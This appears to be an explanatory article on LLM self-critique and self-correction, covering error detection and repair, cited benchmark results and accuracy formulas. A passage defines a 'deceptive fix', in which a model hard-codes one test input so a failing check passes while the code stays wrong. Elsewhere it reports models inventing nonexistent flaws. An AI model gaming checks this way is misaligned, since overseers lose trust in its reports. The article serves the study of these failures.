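# Does LLM self-critique find real flaws or only plausible-sounding ones?

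## What self-critique is and how a reported flaw is shown to be real

Large language models make mistakes in the text they generate, including computer code and mathematical arguments. An easy remedy is to ask the model to check its own output. **Self-critique** is a model's written account of what is wrong with its own output, whether from the same session or another. Self-critique followed by a revision is called **self-correction**. Both are now routine in software work. For example, Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding assistant Claude Code, recommends that a second instance of the model review the work before anyone treats a task as done. How much trust such a review deserves depends on how many of the flaws it reports are real, how many it misses, and whether the revision improves the draft.

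### The loop, on one small function

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers: the middle value or, for a list of even length, the average of the two middle values. The model drafts this:

```
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The draft works for three numbers but fails for four. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3 instead of the median, 2.5. The model then receives the request, the draft and an instruction to look for problems. In its critique, it writes that the function returns the upper of the two middle values for even-length lists instead of their average. It then receives the request, the draft and the critique, and writes a revision with a separate branch for even-length lists. The process can stop there or repeat until the model reports no more problems or reaches the limit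 on rounds.

In this version the model only rereads its work. This is **unaided self-correction**, which research papers usually call "intrinsic". If someone runs the function on 1, 2, 3 and 4 and shows the model the result, the model has **outside feedback**, which is information it did not generate by rereading its work. A scanner report, a proof checker's verdict or an expert's comment is also outside feedback.

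### Origins

The early work aimed to help human graders. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to write critiques of short summaries and gave the critiques to paid labellers looking for flaws. Labellers who saw up to eight model critiques per summary found about 50% more flaws than labellers who saw none, though most of the extra flaws were minor. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had deliberately hidden, and labellers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. Because a person chose which critiques to keep, these figures describe a person and a model together, not the accuracy of the model's critiques alone.

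*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) popularised a loop of critique and revision with no person involved. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each wrote a draft, commented on it and revised it, for up to four rounds, on seven tasks. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but very unevenly. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies, which was based on preference judgements, rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, rated the prompts for Self-Refine's first drafts as weak, so part of the gain may come from fixing flaws that a better first prompt would have avoided. By then several groups had reported that unaided self-correction often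 fails to improve reasoning and can make it worse.

### Noticing, locating, explaining, repairing

A reviewer of the median function has four jobs: notice that something is wrong, locate the fault in the last line, explain that lists of even length need different treatment, and repair the code. Doing one job well doesn't guarantee doing the next one well. A model could explain the fault correctly but then write a repair that averages the wrong pair of elements, the third and fourth of four, which gives 3.5.

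Researchers divide self-critique into slightly different tasks. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) asks models to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, identify the first wrong step, and produce a corrected solution. It has no separate task for explaining the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) does test explanation. It uses solutions from medicine, science, coding and other fields, with the errors marked by experts, and models had to say whether a solution was flawed and what the flaw was. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at naming the error.

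Saunders and colleagues had seen a similar gap within one model. They trained the same model to judge whether an answer had flaws and to describe those flaws. They found no clear sign that the descriptions were catching up with the judgements as models grew. They took this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

Finding the error seems to be the hardest part in many settings. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), citing earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, says this is the limiting factor because models can repair an error once told where it is but cannot reliably find it themselves. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) only partly supports the claim that models can repair errors once told where they are. It tested six models that operate desktop applications and had to recover from an earlier mistake in a long task. The models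 recovered 102 of the corrupted states without a hint, 145 when told that an error existed, and 226 when also told where it was. Even with the location, between 58% and 69% of states stayed broken, depending on the model. Rewriting a line of text is probably much easier than undoing a chain of actions across several programs, so knowing where the error is may make repair easy in the first case but not the second.

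Madaan and colleagues manually examined 35 cases in which their loop had failed to improve a program or a mathematics solution, and found that the critique was usually at fault. The feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33% of the cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

### Three degrees of "self"

"The model checked its own work" can describe three arrangements. The model may review its work in the same conversation, where it still has the request, its earlier reasoning and the draft. The same model may review the work in a fresh session, where it sees little besides the finished version. Or a different model may review it, which is self-critique only in the loose sense that one AI system is checking another.

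One reason to expect the arrangement to matter is **self-leniency**, judging the same work more favourably when it appears to be one's own. Another is **reviewer sycophancy**, a reviewer's tendency to adopt the verdict that the person seems to expect or the prompt suggests. Anthropic's guide recommends a fresh session because the model then "won't be biased toward code it just wrote".

The direct evidence for that advice is weaker than its popularity suggests. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write thirty pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), plant five errors in each, and then review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, a number out of 100 that falls when a review misses planted errors or reports things that weren't planted. A fresh session scored 28.6 and a review in the original conversation scored 27.1, a difference that could easily be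 due to chance. A second pass in the original conversation scored 21.7, reliably worse than a fresh session. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, then gave the same pieces to other models. GPT-5.4 did best, at 32.3, but was not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session.

These are small experiments with known problems. Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified. The fresh session also differed from the original conversation in a second way, because the reviewer no longer saw the request. One result from a single run is still suggestive. Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, but both found only 35 of those. Two Claude reviews together found 64.

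Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems with known answers. Each reviewing model saw a problem and a proposed answer and judged whether the answer was correct. The study measured how much accuracy would rise if one kept only the answers the reviewer accepted. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Reviewers accepted wrong answers more often when the model that wrote them usually produced solutions similar to their own. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer, so a different model is not a fully independent reviewer.

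Results from one arrangement therefore do not necessarily apply to another. If GPT-5.4 finds a bug in Claude's code, the bug was findable, but Claude might still have missed it. Kamoi and colleagues rule out such experiments as tests of whether a model can improve its own answers, because the second model may be better at the task. A model that misses a flaw in the original conversation might still recognise it in a fresh session. Success in a fresh session also does not show what the model would do in the middle of a long piece of work.

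### How to confirm a flaw

A reported flaw is **real** if something other than the critique confirms it, and **invented** if it does not exist in the reviewed work. A model can describe both kinds equally well, so fluent, specific prose does not help tell them apart.

A failing test shows that the flaw in the median function is real. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the function returns 3, but the correct median is 2.5. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of evidence a "witness". Other examples are counterexamples, algebraic slips and internal contradictions. Someone who could not certify a fifty-page proof may still be able to check whether one step follows from the one before. A valid witness proves that an answer is wrong, but failing to find one does not prove that the answer is right.

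Each form of confirmation has its own way of going wrong:

- A test can demand something that the request did not. The median function crashes on an empty list, but the user had ruled out empty lists.
- A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof in a formal language, is very reliable about the formal statement. That statement may differ from what the author meant. Marro and colleagues make the general point that such tools still need well-specified inputs.
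- Experts disagree. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people who had written deliberately misleading summaries accepted only 73% of the criticisms that unassisted labellers made of them, and 71% of those that labellers made with the model's help.
- A repair can work for reasons unrelated to the critique. Suppose the critique objects that the median function reorders the user's list. It does not, because `sorted` makes a copy. If the model responds by replacing the whole body with a library routine, every test will pass and the alleged flaw will look confirmed. In 33% of the 35 successful cases that Madaan and colleagues examined, the feedback was partly wrong.

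Many experiments avoid these difficulties by planting errors, so that the right answer is known in advance. But the planted errors are rarely the only ones. Song's scoring counts a correct report of any other defect as a false alarm. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a later check showed that 137 of 195 apparent false alarms concerned defective programs.

### Plausible and wrong

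The complaint about reordering the list is an invented flaw. A less obvious failure is a critique that is true but makes no difference to the user, such as an objection that the median function has no type annotations. Prompts encourage critiques like these. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even of perfect answers, and Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will "usually report some, even when the work is sound".

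A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. If a reviewer rejects the faulty median function because it "reorders the list", a benchmark that scores only verdicts will still give it full marks. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests model reviews of code for computer chips, checked the reasons given for 1,309 correct detections and found that 94% named the real defect, though some of the weaker models cited defects that did not exist. For ordinary programs, how often the reason is right depends on what counts as a correct explanation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that reviewers often misidentified the type of bug, while the replication in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found that 99.5% of correct rejections pointed to the planted change. The hardest cases are arguments that reach the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. When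 Recchia and colleagues asked for the fault in such arguments, the best model gave the reference answer 40% of the time and human experts 26%.

Finally, a model may make a **deceptive fix**, an edit that makes a checker's warning disappear but leaves the underlying problem in place. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive. For example, a model could add a line to the median function that returns 2.5 whenever the input is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The failing test would then pass, but the function would still be wrong for almost every other list of even length.

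### Counting errors

**Recall** is the share of existing flaws that the reviewer reports, and **precision** is the share of reported flaws that are real. When the reviewer judges a whole piece of work, a **false rejection** is a verdict that correct work is wrong, and a **false acceptance** is a verdict that flawed work is correct. Lu and colleagues call a false acceptance a "false positive", because in their paper a positive verdict is an acceptance. The **wrong-to-right rate** is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the **right-to-wrong rate** is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong.

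High recall and a low rate of false rejection do not guarantee good precision. Take a reviewer that catches 90% of buggy programs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, and assume that whenever it flags a buggy program it names the actual bug. Its precision depends on how many bugs there were to find:

| Per 100 programs | 10 are buggy | 2 are buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs flagged | 9 | 1.8 |
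| Correct programs flagged | 9 | 9.8 |
| Share of flags that are real | 50% | about 16% |

If a fraction *p* of programs is buggy, and a reviewer has recall *r* and false-rejection rate *f*, then its precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A reviewer with 90% recall and a 10% false-rejection rate would reach 90% precision on a benchmark in which half the programs are buggy. Such balanced benchmarks are common. The science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, for example, come with 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions. Precision measured on a balanced test can greatly overstate precision on work that is mostly sound, and the gap grows as the models that write the work improve. If only 2 programs in 100 were buggy, the same reviewer would have to cut its false-rejection rate from 10% to below 2% for half its flags to be real.

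Asking a model to check its reasoning again may lead it to report more flaws, including false ones. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked their own reasoning over several rounds. They flagged a growing share of the wrong answers, but the share of correct answers they left alone fell sharply.

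## Theory: when critique and revision should raise accuracy

Revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. That depends partly on how many of the first answers were right, so the same reviewer can raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's.

### One round

Suppose a model answers a set of questions, then critiques and revises every answer. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *w* the wrong-to-right rate and *c* the right-to-wrong rate. The right answers after revision are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

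new accuracy = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

Subtracting *p* gives the change, (1 − *p*)*w* − *pc*. Revision therefore helps only if (1 − *p*)*w* exceeds *pc*, which happens when *p* is below *w*/(*w* + *c*). With *w* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.05, the break-even accuracy is 80%:

| Right at first, per 100 | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 3 | 65 |
| 80 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
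| 90 | 2 | 4.5 | 87.5 |

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the condition as a ratio, with accuracy rising only if *w* is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *c*. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of the first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 will lower its accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

The formula is true by definition for any set of answers graded by the same rule before and after revision. It makes a prediction only when someone applies values of *w* and *c* measured on earlier questions to new ones. Reitich tried this with a model that re-solved arithmetic problems after seeing another model's worked solution. Rates estimated on an even mix of difficulty levels predicted accuracy on a fresh sample with the same mix with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. The average error rose to about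 7 points when all the test problems came from one level.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula under other names. Its "confidence" is the share of right answers that a model keeps (1 − *c*), and its "critique" is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs (*w*). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B kept 91.7% and repaired 44.9%, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. If Llama had started at GPT-4 Turbo's 93.6% with its own two rates, its accuracy would have fallen to 88.7%.

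Prompts tend to raise or lower both rates together. Averaged across three benchmarks, a prompt that pushed Llama 3 8B to look for errors raised *w* from 29% to 49% and *c* from 9% to 32%. The break-even accuracy calculated from those averages fell from 76% to 60%.

One response is to revise only the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that on questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) trained classifiers to decide whether to revise a first answer, using features such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no reading questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for another model, on questions about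 cause and effect, selective revision lost the entire 28-point gain that revising everything would have brought. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

### Inside the two rates

If a model changes only the answers it rejects, each rate is a product:

- *w* = detection (the share of wrong answers it rejects) × repair (the share of those it then gets right)
- *c* = false alarm (the share of right answers it rejects) × damage (the share of those it then gets wrong)

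The example's *w* of 0.20 could come from detecting half the wrong answers and repairing 40% of those. Its *c* of 0.05 could come from a 10% false-alarm rate, with half the false alarms ending in a wrong answer. Halving the false alarms would raise the break-even accuracy from 80% to 89%. Doubling the detection rate would have the same effect, but would require detecting every wrong answer.

The products fail when a model also changes answers that it would have accepted. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku rejected only 10% of its wrong solutions when asked whether they were correct. When asked to check and correct the same solutions, it repaired 29%. The paper suggests that some models fix errors "accidentally", by solving the problem again without recognising what was wrong. But the two tests used different prompts, so the model may have detected more errors in the second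 than it reported in the first.

### Repeated rounds

If *w* and *c* stay constant, accuracy converges on *w*/(*w* + *c*), the break-even point of 80%, as revision is repeated. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 1 − *w* − *c*, which is 0.75 here. Over three rounds, a model that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 68.8% and 71.6%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%, 85.6% and 84.2%.

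Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round and found that the predicted curves closely matched five rounds of actual revision. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged on the same level each time. With a perfect checker that protects every right answer, *c* is zero and accuracy rises towards 100%.

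The assumption of constant rates is strong. Suppose half the wrong answers are slips, which revision repairs 40% of the time, and half rest on misconceptions, which it never repairs. The wrong-to-right rate *w* is 20% in the first round, but as slips are repaired it falls to 15% in the second and below 11% in the third. If the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, the constant-rate formula predicts that accuracy will approach 100%, but in this example it stalls once the slips run out. The right-to-wrong rate can also fall, because the right answers that are easiest to overturn are lost first.

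Yang and colleagues defend the assumption of constant rates on two grounds: the model sees only its latest answer in each round, and both rates stayed nearly constant for Llama 3 8B. The first ground doesn't apply to a conversation that keeps the earlier critiques. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) also tracked accuracy over five rounds and found that most curves were fairly flat after the first round. If the rates stayed at 0.20 and 0.05, accuracy should change three-quarters as much in the second round as in the first, so a clear gain followed by a flat line suggests that the rates had fallen.

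### The accuracy-correction paradox

The formula treats *p* and *w* as separate quantities, but a better model may also make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* calls this the **accuracy-correction paradox**. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 got 66% right and repaired 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and repaired 43 of 148 (29%). The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, though the models classified the errors themselves.

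DeepSeek's 30 errors are too few to establish the pattern. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35% and contains both of the other models' rates. The experiment also revised only wrong answers, so it gives no evidence about *c*. Still, the counts show that a strong model can spoil very few right answers before revision lowers its accuracy. If DeepSeek had also revised its 470 right answers and spoiled six of them, its accuracy would have fallen. GPT-3.5 could have spoiled 44 of its 332 and still improved.

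*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for deeper errors. It used 15 models as both writers and reviewers of answers, and reviewers rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. This measures detection, which is only one part of *w*. *Confidence v.s. Critique* reports mixed figures for *w* itself. On GSM8K, the larger Qwen2.5 model repaired a smaller share of its errors than the smaller one (7.5% against 14.5%), but the larger Llama 3 model repaired a slightly larger share than its smaller counterpart (48.1% against 44.9%).

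### Is checking easier than producing?

The main reason to expect self-critique to work is that one counterexample refutes a general claim. A median function must work for every list, but a critic needs to find only one list on which it fails. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factoring, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them to check the result is trivial.

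Researchers measure this advantage as the **generation-verification gap**. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a model write many answers to each question and score them itself. The gap is the change in the answers' average quality after filtering or reweighting by those scores. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every scoring method. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank with the ability of the model that wrote the answers.

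A positive gap does not mean that revision will help. Suppose 90% of the first answers are right, and the reviewer from the earlier example rejects half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Discarding the rejected answers leaves a set that is 94% right, but having the model revise them lowers accuracy to 87.5%. Filtering raises accuracy whenever the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, though here it leaves 14 questions in 100 needing a new answer. A positive gap also does not require critique. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found one on three datasets by taking the most common answer.

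The advantage also varies by task. Someone asked to list politicians born in New York can check the list one name at a time, and Kamoi and colleagues consider such tasks well suited to self-correction. They conclude that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only in certain tasks where checking is exceptionally easy. The advantage is smaller when recalling a single fact, such as a date, because checking it usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which used invented facts to control what models had seen in training, found an advantage only within a certain range of exposure to those facts.

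### When the reviewer shares the mistake

The counterexample argument assumes that the reviewer will recognise a counterexample. A model that has learned the wrong rule for the median of an even-length list will accept the faulty function, and it would also write tests that the function passes.

Correlated mistakes can greatly reduce the share of an author's errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose the author and the reviewer each get a fraction *q* of problems wrong, and the reviewer catches an error exactly when it would have solved that problem correctly. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the reviewer catches a fraction (1 − *q*)(1 − ρ) of the author's errors. With *q* = 0.2, that fraction is 80% when their mistakes are independent, 40% when the correlation is 0.5, and zero when it is 1.

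If false alarms come only from the reviewer's own mistakes, they fall in the same proportion, and review becomes less useful without becoming harmful. Review can do harm when false alarms have another source, such as a prompt that demands criticism. Suppose 80% of first answers are right, repair succeeds 40% of the time and *c* stays at 0.05. Revision then raises accuracy by 2.4 points if mistakes are independent, but lowers it by 0.8 points if their correlation is 0.5.

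Repeated checks add less accuracy when they tend to miss the same errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated the effect of repeated checks when half the answers are right, each check catches 70% of the wrong ones, and no check rejects a right one. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be right. If the verdicts of any two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to 95.3%, because the errors that survive the early checks are the ones later checks are most likely to miss. If the checker always misses a particular tenth of the wrong answers, no number of checks will raise the figure above 91%.

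Han recommends checking with a different model family or an outside tool rather than adding more checks of the same kind. The case for a different family is uncertain. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from using a different family, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairing models from different families reduced shared error by less than one percentage point.

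A model that accepts many of its own errors may be just as lenient with other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, therefore tests whether models accept their own wrong answers more often than other models', after adjusting for each reviewer's leniency and for how easily each model's errors pass review. It hides from the reviewers which model wrote each answer.

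### What a fair test needs

Critique and revision use extra computation, so a fair test compares them with fresh attempts that use the same amount. One round takes three model calls (a draft, a critique and a revision), and in the example it raised accuracy from 60% to 65%. If a model instead makes three independent attempts at a two-choice question, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts, so voting usually gains less than this. Measuring how much less requires a direct comparison.

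*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) comes close to such a comparison. On competition mathematics problems, a small Qwen model scored 29.4% with a majority vote over eight attempts. It scored 58.0% when it also put each attempt through four rounds of continuation, critique and correction. The refined version takes 104 model calls instead of eight, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the vote alone with the same amount of computation.

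Another control is a placebo critique, a text of similar length and tone with no information about the draft's errors. If revision helps just as much after a placebo, the gain came from another attempt at the problem. Bilal and colleagues ran a weaker version of this test by removing the critique but keeping the other steps. The small model still scored 55.6%, so the critiques accounted for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained over voting.

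The procedure must also not use the answer key to choose what to revise or when to stop. Reitich illustrates this with Huang and colleagues' 2024 results for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. Unaided self-correction reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183. A version that stopped revising an answer once it matched the key raised the number to 195. That version could not spoil a right answer, so *c* was zero by design and any repair raised the total.

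Kamoi and colleagues add that the first draft should have a strong prompt and, as far as possible, the same information as the revision. Reitich recommends recording each answer before and after review, because totals don't show how often review repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. The fall from 191 to 183 could reflect anything from no repairs and 8 spoiled answers to 9 repairs and 17 spoiled. Unchanged totals need checking too. In one of Zhang's runs, a model had 533 right answers both before and after review, but in 432 cases the program had kept the first answer by default, without the model explicitly deciding to keep it.

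## Experiments that ask a model to recheck problems with known answers

The most common test of self-correction uses problems with known answers. Experimenters ask a model to solve a problem, look for mistakes in its answer, and then answer again, and they score both answers. The difference between the scores measures the net effect of critique and revision, but not whether the critique was accurate.

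*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which GPT-3.5 reached the right answer after making a false criticism of its own work. It had to calculate what Christina will spend on gift bags at $2 each if she has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The answer is $24. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. In its review, it wrote that it had been wrong to say that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, although that figure comes from the problem. Its new calculation still gave $24, so the exchange counts as a successful correction.

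In another exchange, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, will spend $75 in 30 days. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake it had not made and changed the answer.

### The negative results of 2023

Huang and colleagues gave this test to four models that were prominent at the time. Each model reviewed its own answers in the same conversation, for up to two rounds, with no tools and no answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any review, after one round and after two.

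| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Every model ended below its starting score. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per dataset, so GPT-4 Turbo's final score on common-sense questions is just two correct answers below its starting score. The drops for Llama 2 on both datasets and for GPT-3.5 on the common-sense questions are too large to be chance.

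GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it introduced an error more often than it corrected one. Huang and colleagues suggest that rechecking did more harm on the common-sense questions because their wrong options are usually related to the question. A request to find problems, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", can then push a model towards another option.

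How much accuracy fell depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt only asked Llama 2 to verify its answer and explain, its mathematics score fell by 4 points in the first round instead of 18.5, but its common-sense score fell even further, to 24%. None of the three wordings Huang and colleagues tried raised the accuracy of Llama 2 or GPT-4 Turbo.

### Where the earlier gains had come from

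Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same datasets. Huang and colleagues found that two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. When the team did the same with GPT-3.5, its score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

That gain is weak evidence about the quality of the model's critiques. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a program told that its answer is wrong can pick another. Guessing at random from the remaining four, without repeats, would fix half the errors in two rounds and bring the score to 87.9%.

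Another gain from revision came from a weak first prompt. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, and the model learned this only from the feedback step. Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5, and revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added the missing instruction to the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8%, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%.

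### Puzzles that a program can check

School mathematics was already easy for GPT-4, which left little room for improvement. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on harder problems whose solutions a program can check:

- Game of 24: combine four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.
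- Blocksworld: plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same planning problems with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in a separate query. If the check failed, GPT-4 tried again, given all its earlier attempts and critiques, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a reliable program checked the solution and reported either only that it was wrong or also what the first error was. In a final version, GPT-4 received no feedback. It answered the original question up to 15 times, and the program accepted the first correct solution. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

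| | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | Fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

When the model critiqued its own answers, its score fell on three kinds of problem and rose on Blocksworld. When a program checked the answers instead, all four scores rose. On the first three, asking the model again without feedback kept most or all of that gain, so the program's recognition of a correct solution mattered more than its feedback. On Blocksworld, the model solved 87 problems when told its first faulty step and 68 with fresh attempts, which suggests that true and specific criticism can help considerably.

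GPT-4's self-checks failed mainly by rejecting correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its overall accuracy was still 72% and 80%, because most of the proposed solutions were wrong. Rejecting every solution would have scored 76% and 79%. On ordinary Blocksworld, where the self-critique loop helped, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of the correct plans and accepted 19% of the flawed ones.

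In an appendix that complicates the negative verdict, Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 reason step by step before judging each solution. For Game of 24, its false rejections fell from 21% to 4% and its false acceptances from 10% to 0.2%. The self-critique loop then solved 32 problems instead of 3, close to the 38 solved with the program's help. For graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct solutions, and the loop solved no problems. So the model could improve its answers without outside feedback if it could check them accurately, and a better prompt sometimes made its checks accurate.

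### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding errors and repairing them separately, because a low score after revision does not show which of the two failed. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of simple puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. For four of the five, at least three people without special training marked the first wrong step, and they almost always agreed. A program marked most of the solutions for the fifth, which involved matching brackets.

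Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%. PaLM 2, the only model reviewing its own work, reached about 25% at best.

Asking about every step separately usually raised the overall score, because most of the solutions contained an error. It also made the models report errors in more of the flawless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional question gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. If the chance were 5% per step, a flawless solution with 12 steps would receive at least one false alarm 46% of the time.

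For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 restart its solution at the step marked as wrong. The model kept the earlier steps, replaced the wrong step with a different one, and continued to a new answer, without seeing any written criticism. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%, about half as many on four of the five puzzles. Knowing the true location helped, but some of the gain came from trying again.

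The restarts also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. For the puzzle about swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculated that the procedure would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99%, which is well above the break-even point, to 92.8%. When they simulated less reliable error locations, repairs outweighed damage on most puzzles once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. None of the five models reached that level overall.

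*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) later asked models to find the first wrong step in students' math solutions. The models still struggled, even when given a correct solution for comparison.

### Checking the criticisms themselves

Stechly and colleagues checked GPT-4's statements about the colourings as well as its final answers. In 100 responses to correct colourings, GPT-4 cited a nonexistent connection in 72 and misstated a point's colour in 29. Most of the false rejections therefore included specific, invented flaws.

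The verdict also sometimes contradicted the stated reason. GPT-4 calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% of the correct Game of 24 expressions but accepted only 79.1% of the correct expressions, so it must have rejected some after calculating the right value.

Scoring only the final answer can also penalize a reviewer for finding a real flaw. Of Tyen and colleagues' solutions to 300 logic puzzles, 45 reached the right answer but 294 contained a faulty step, so at least 39 of the right answers came from flawed solutions. A reviewer that pointed out the faulty step in one of these would be correct, but a test that compared its verdict with the final answer would count it as a false rejection.

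### The 2024 survey and newer tests

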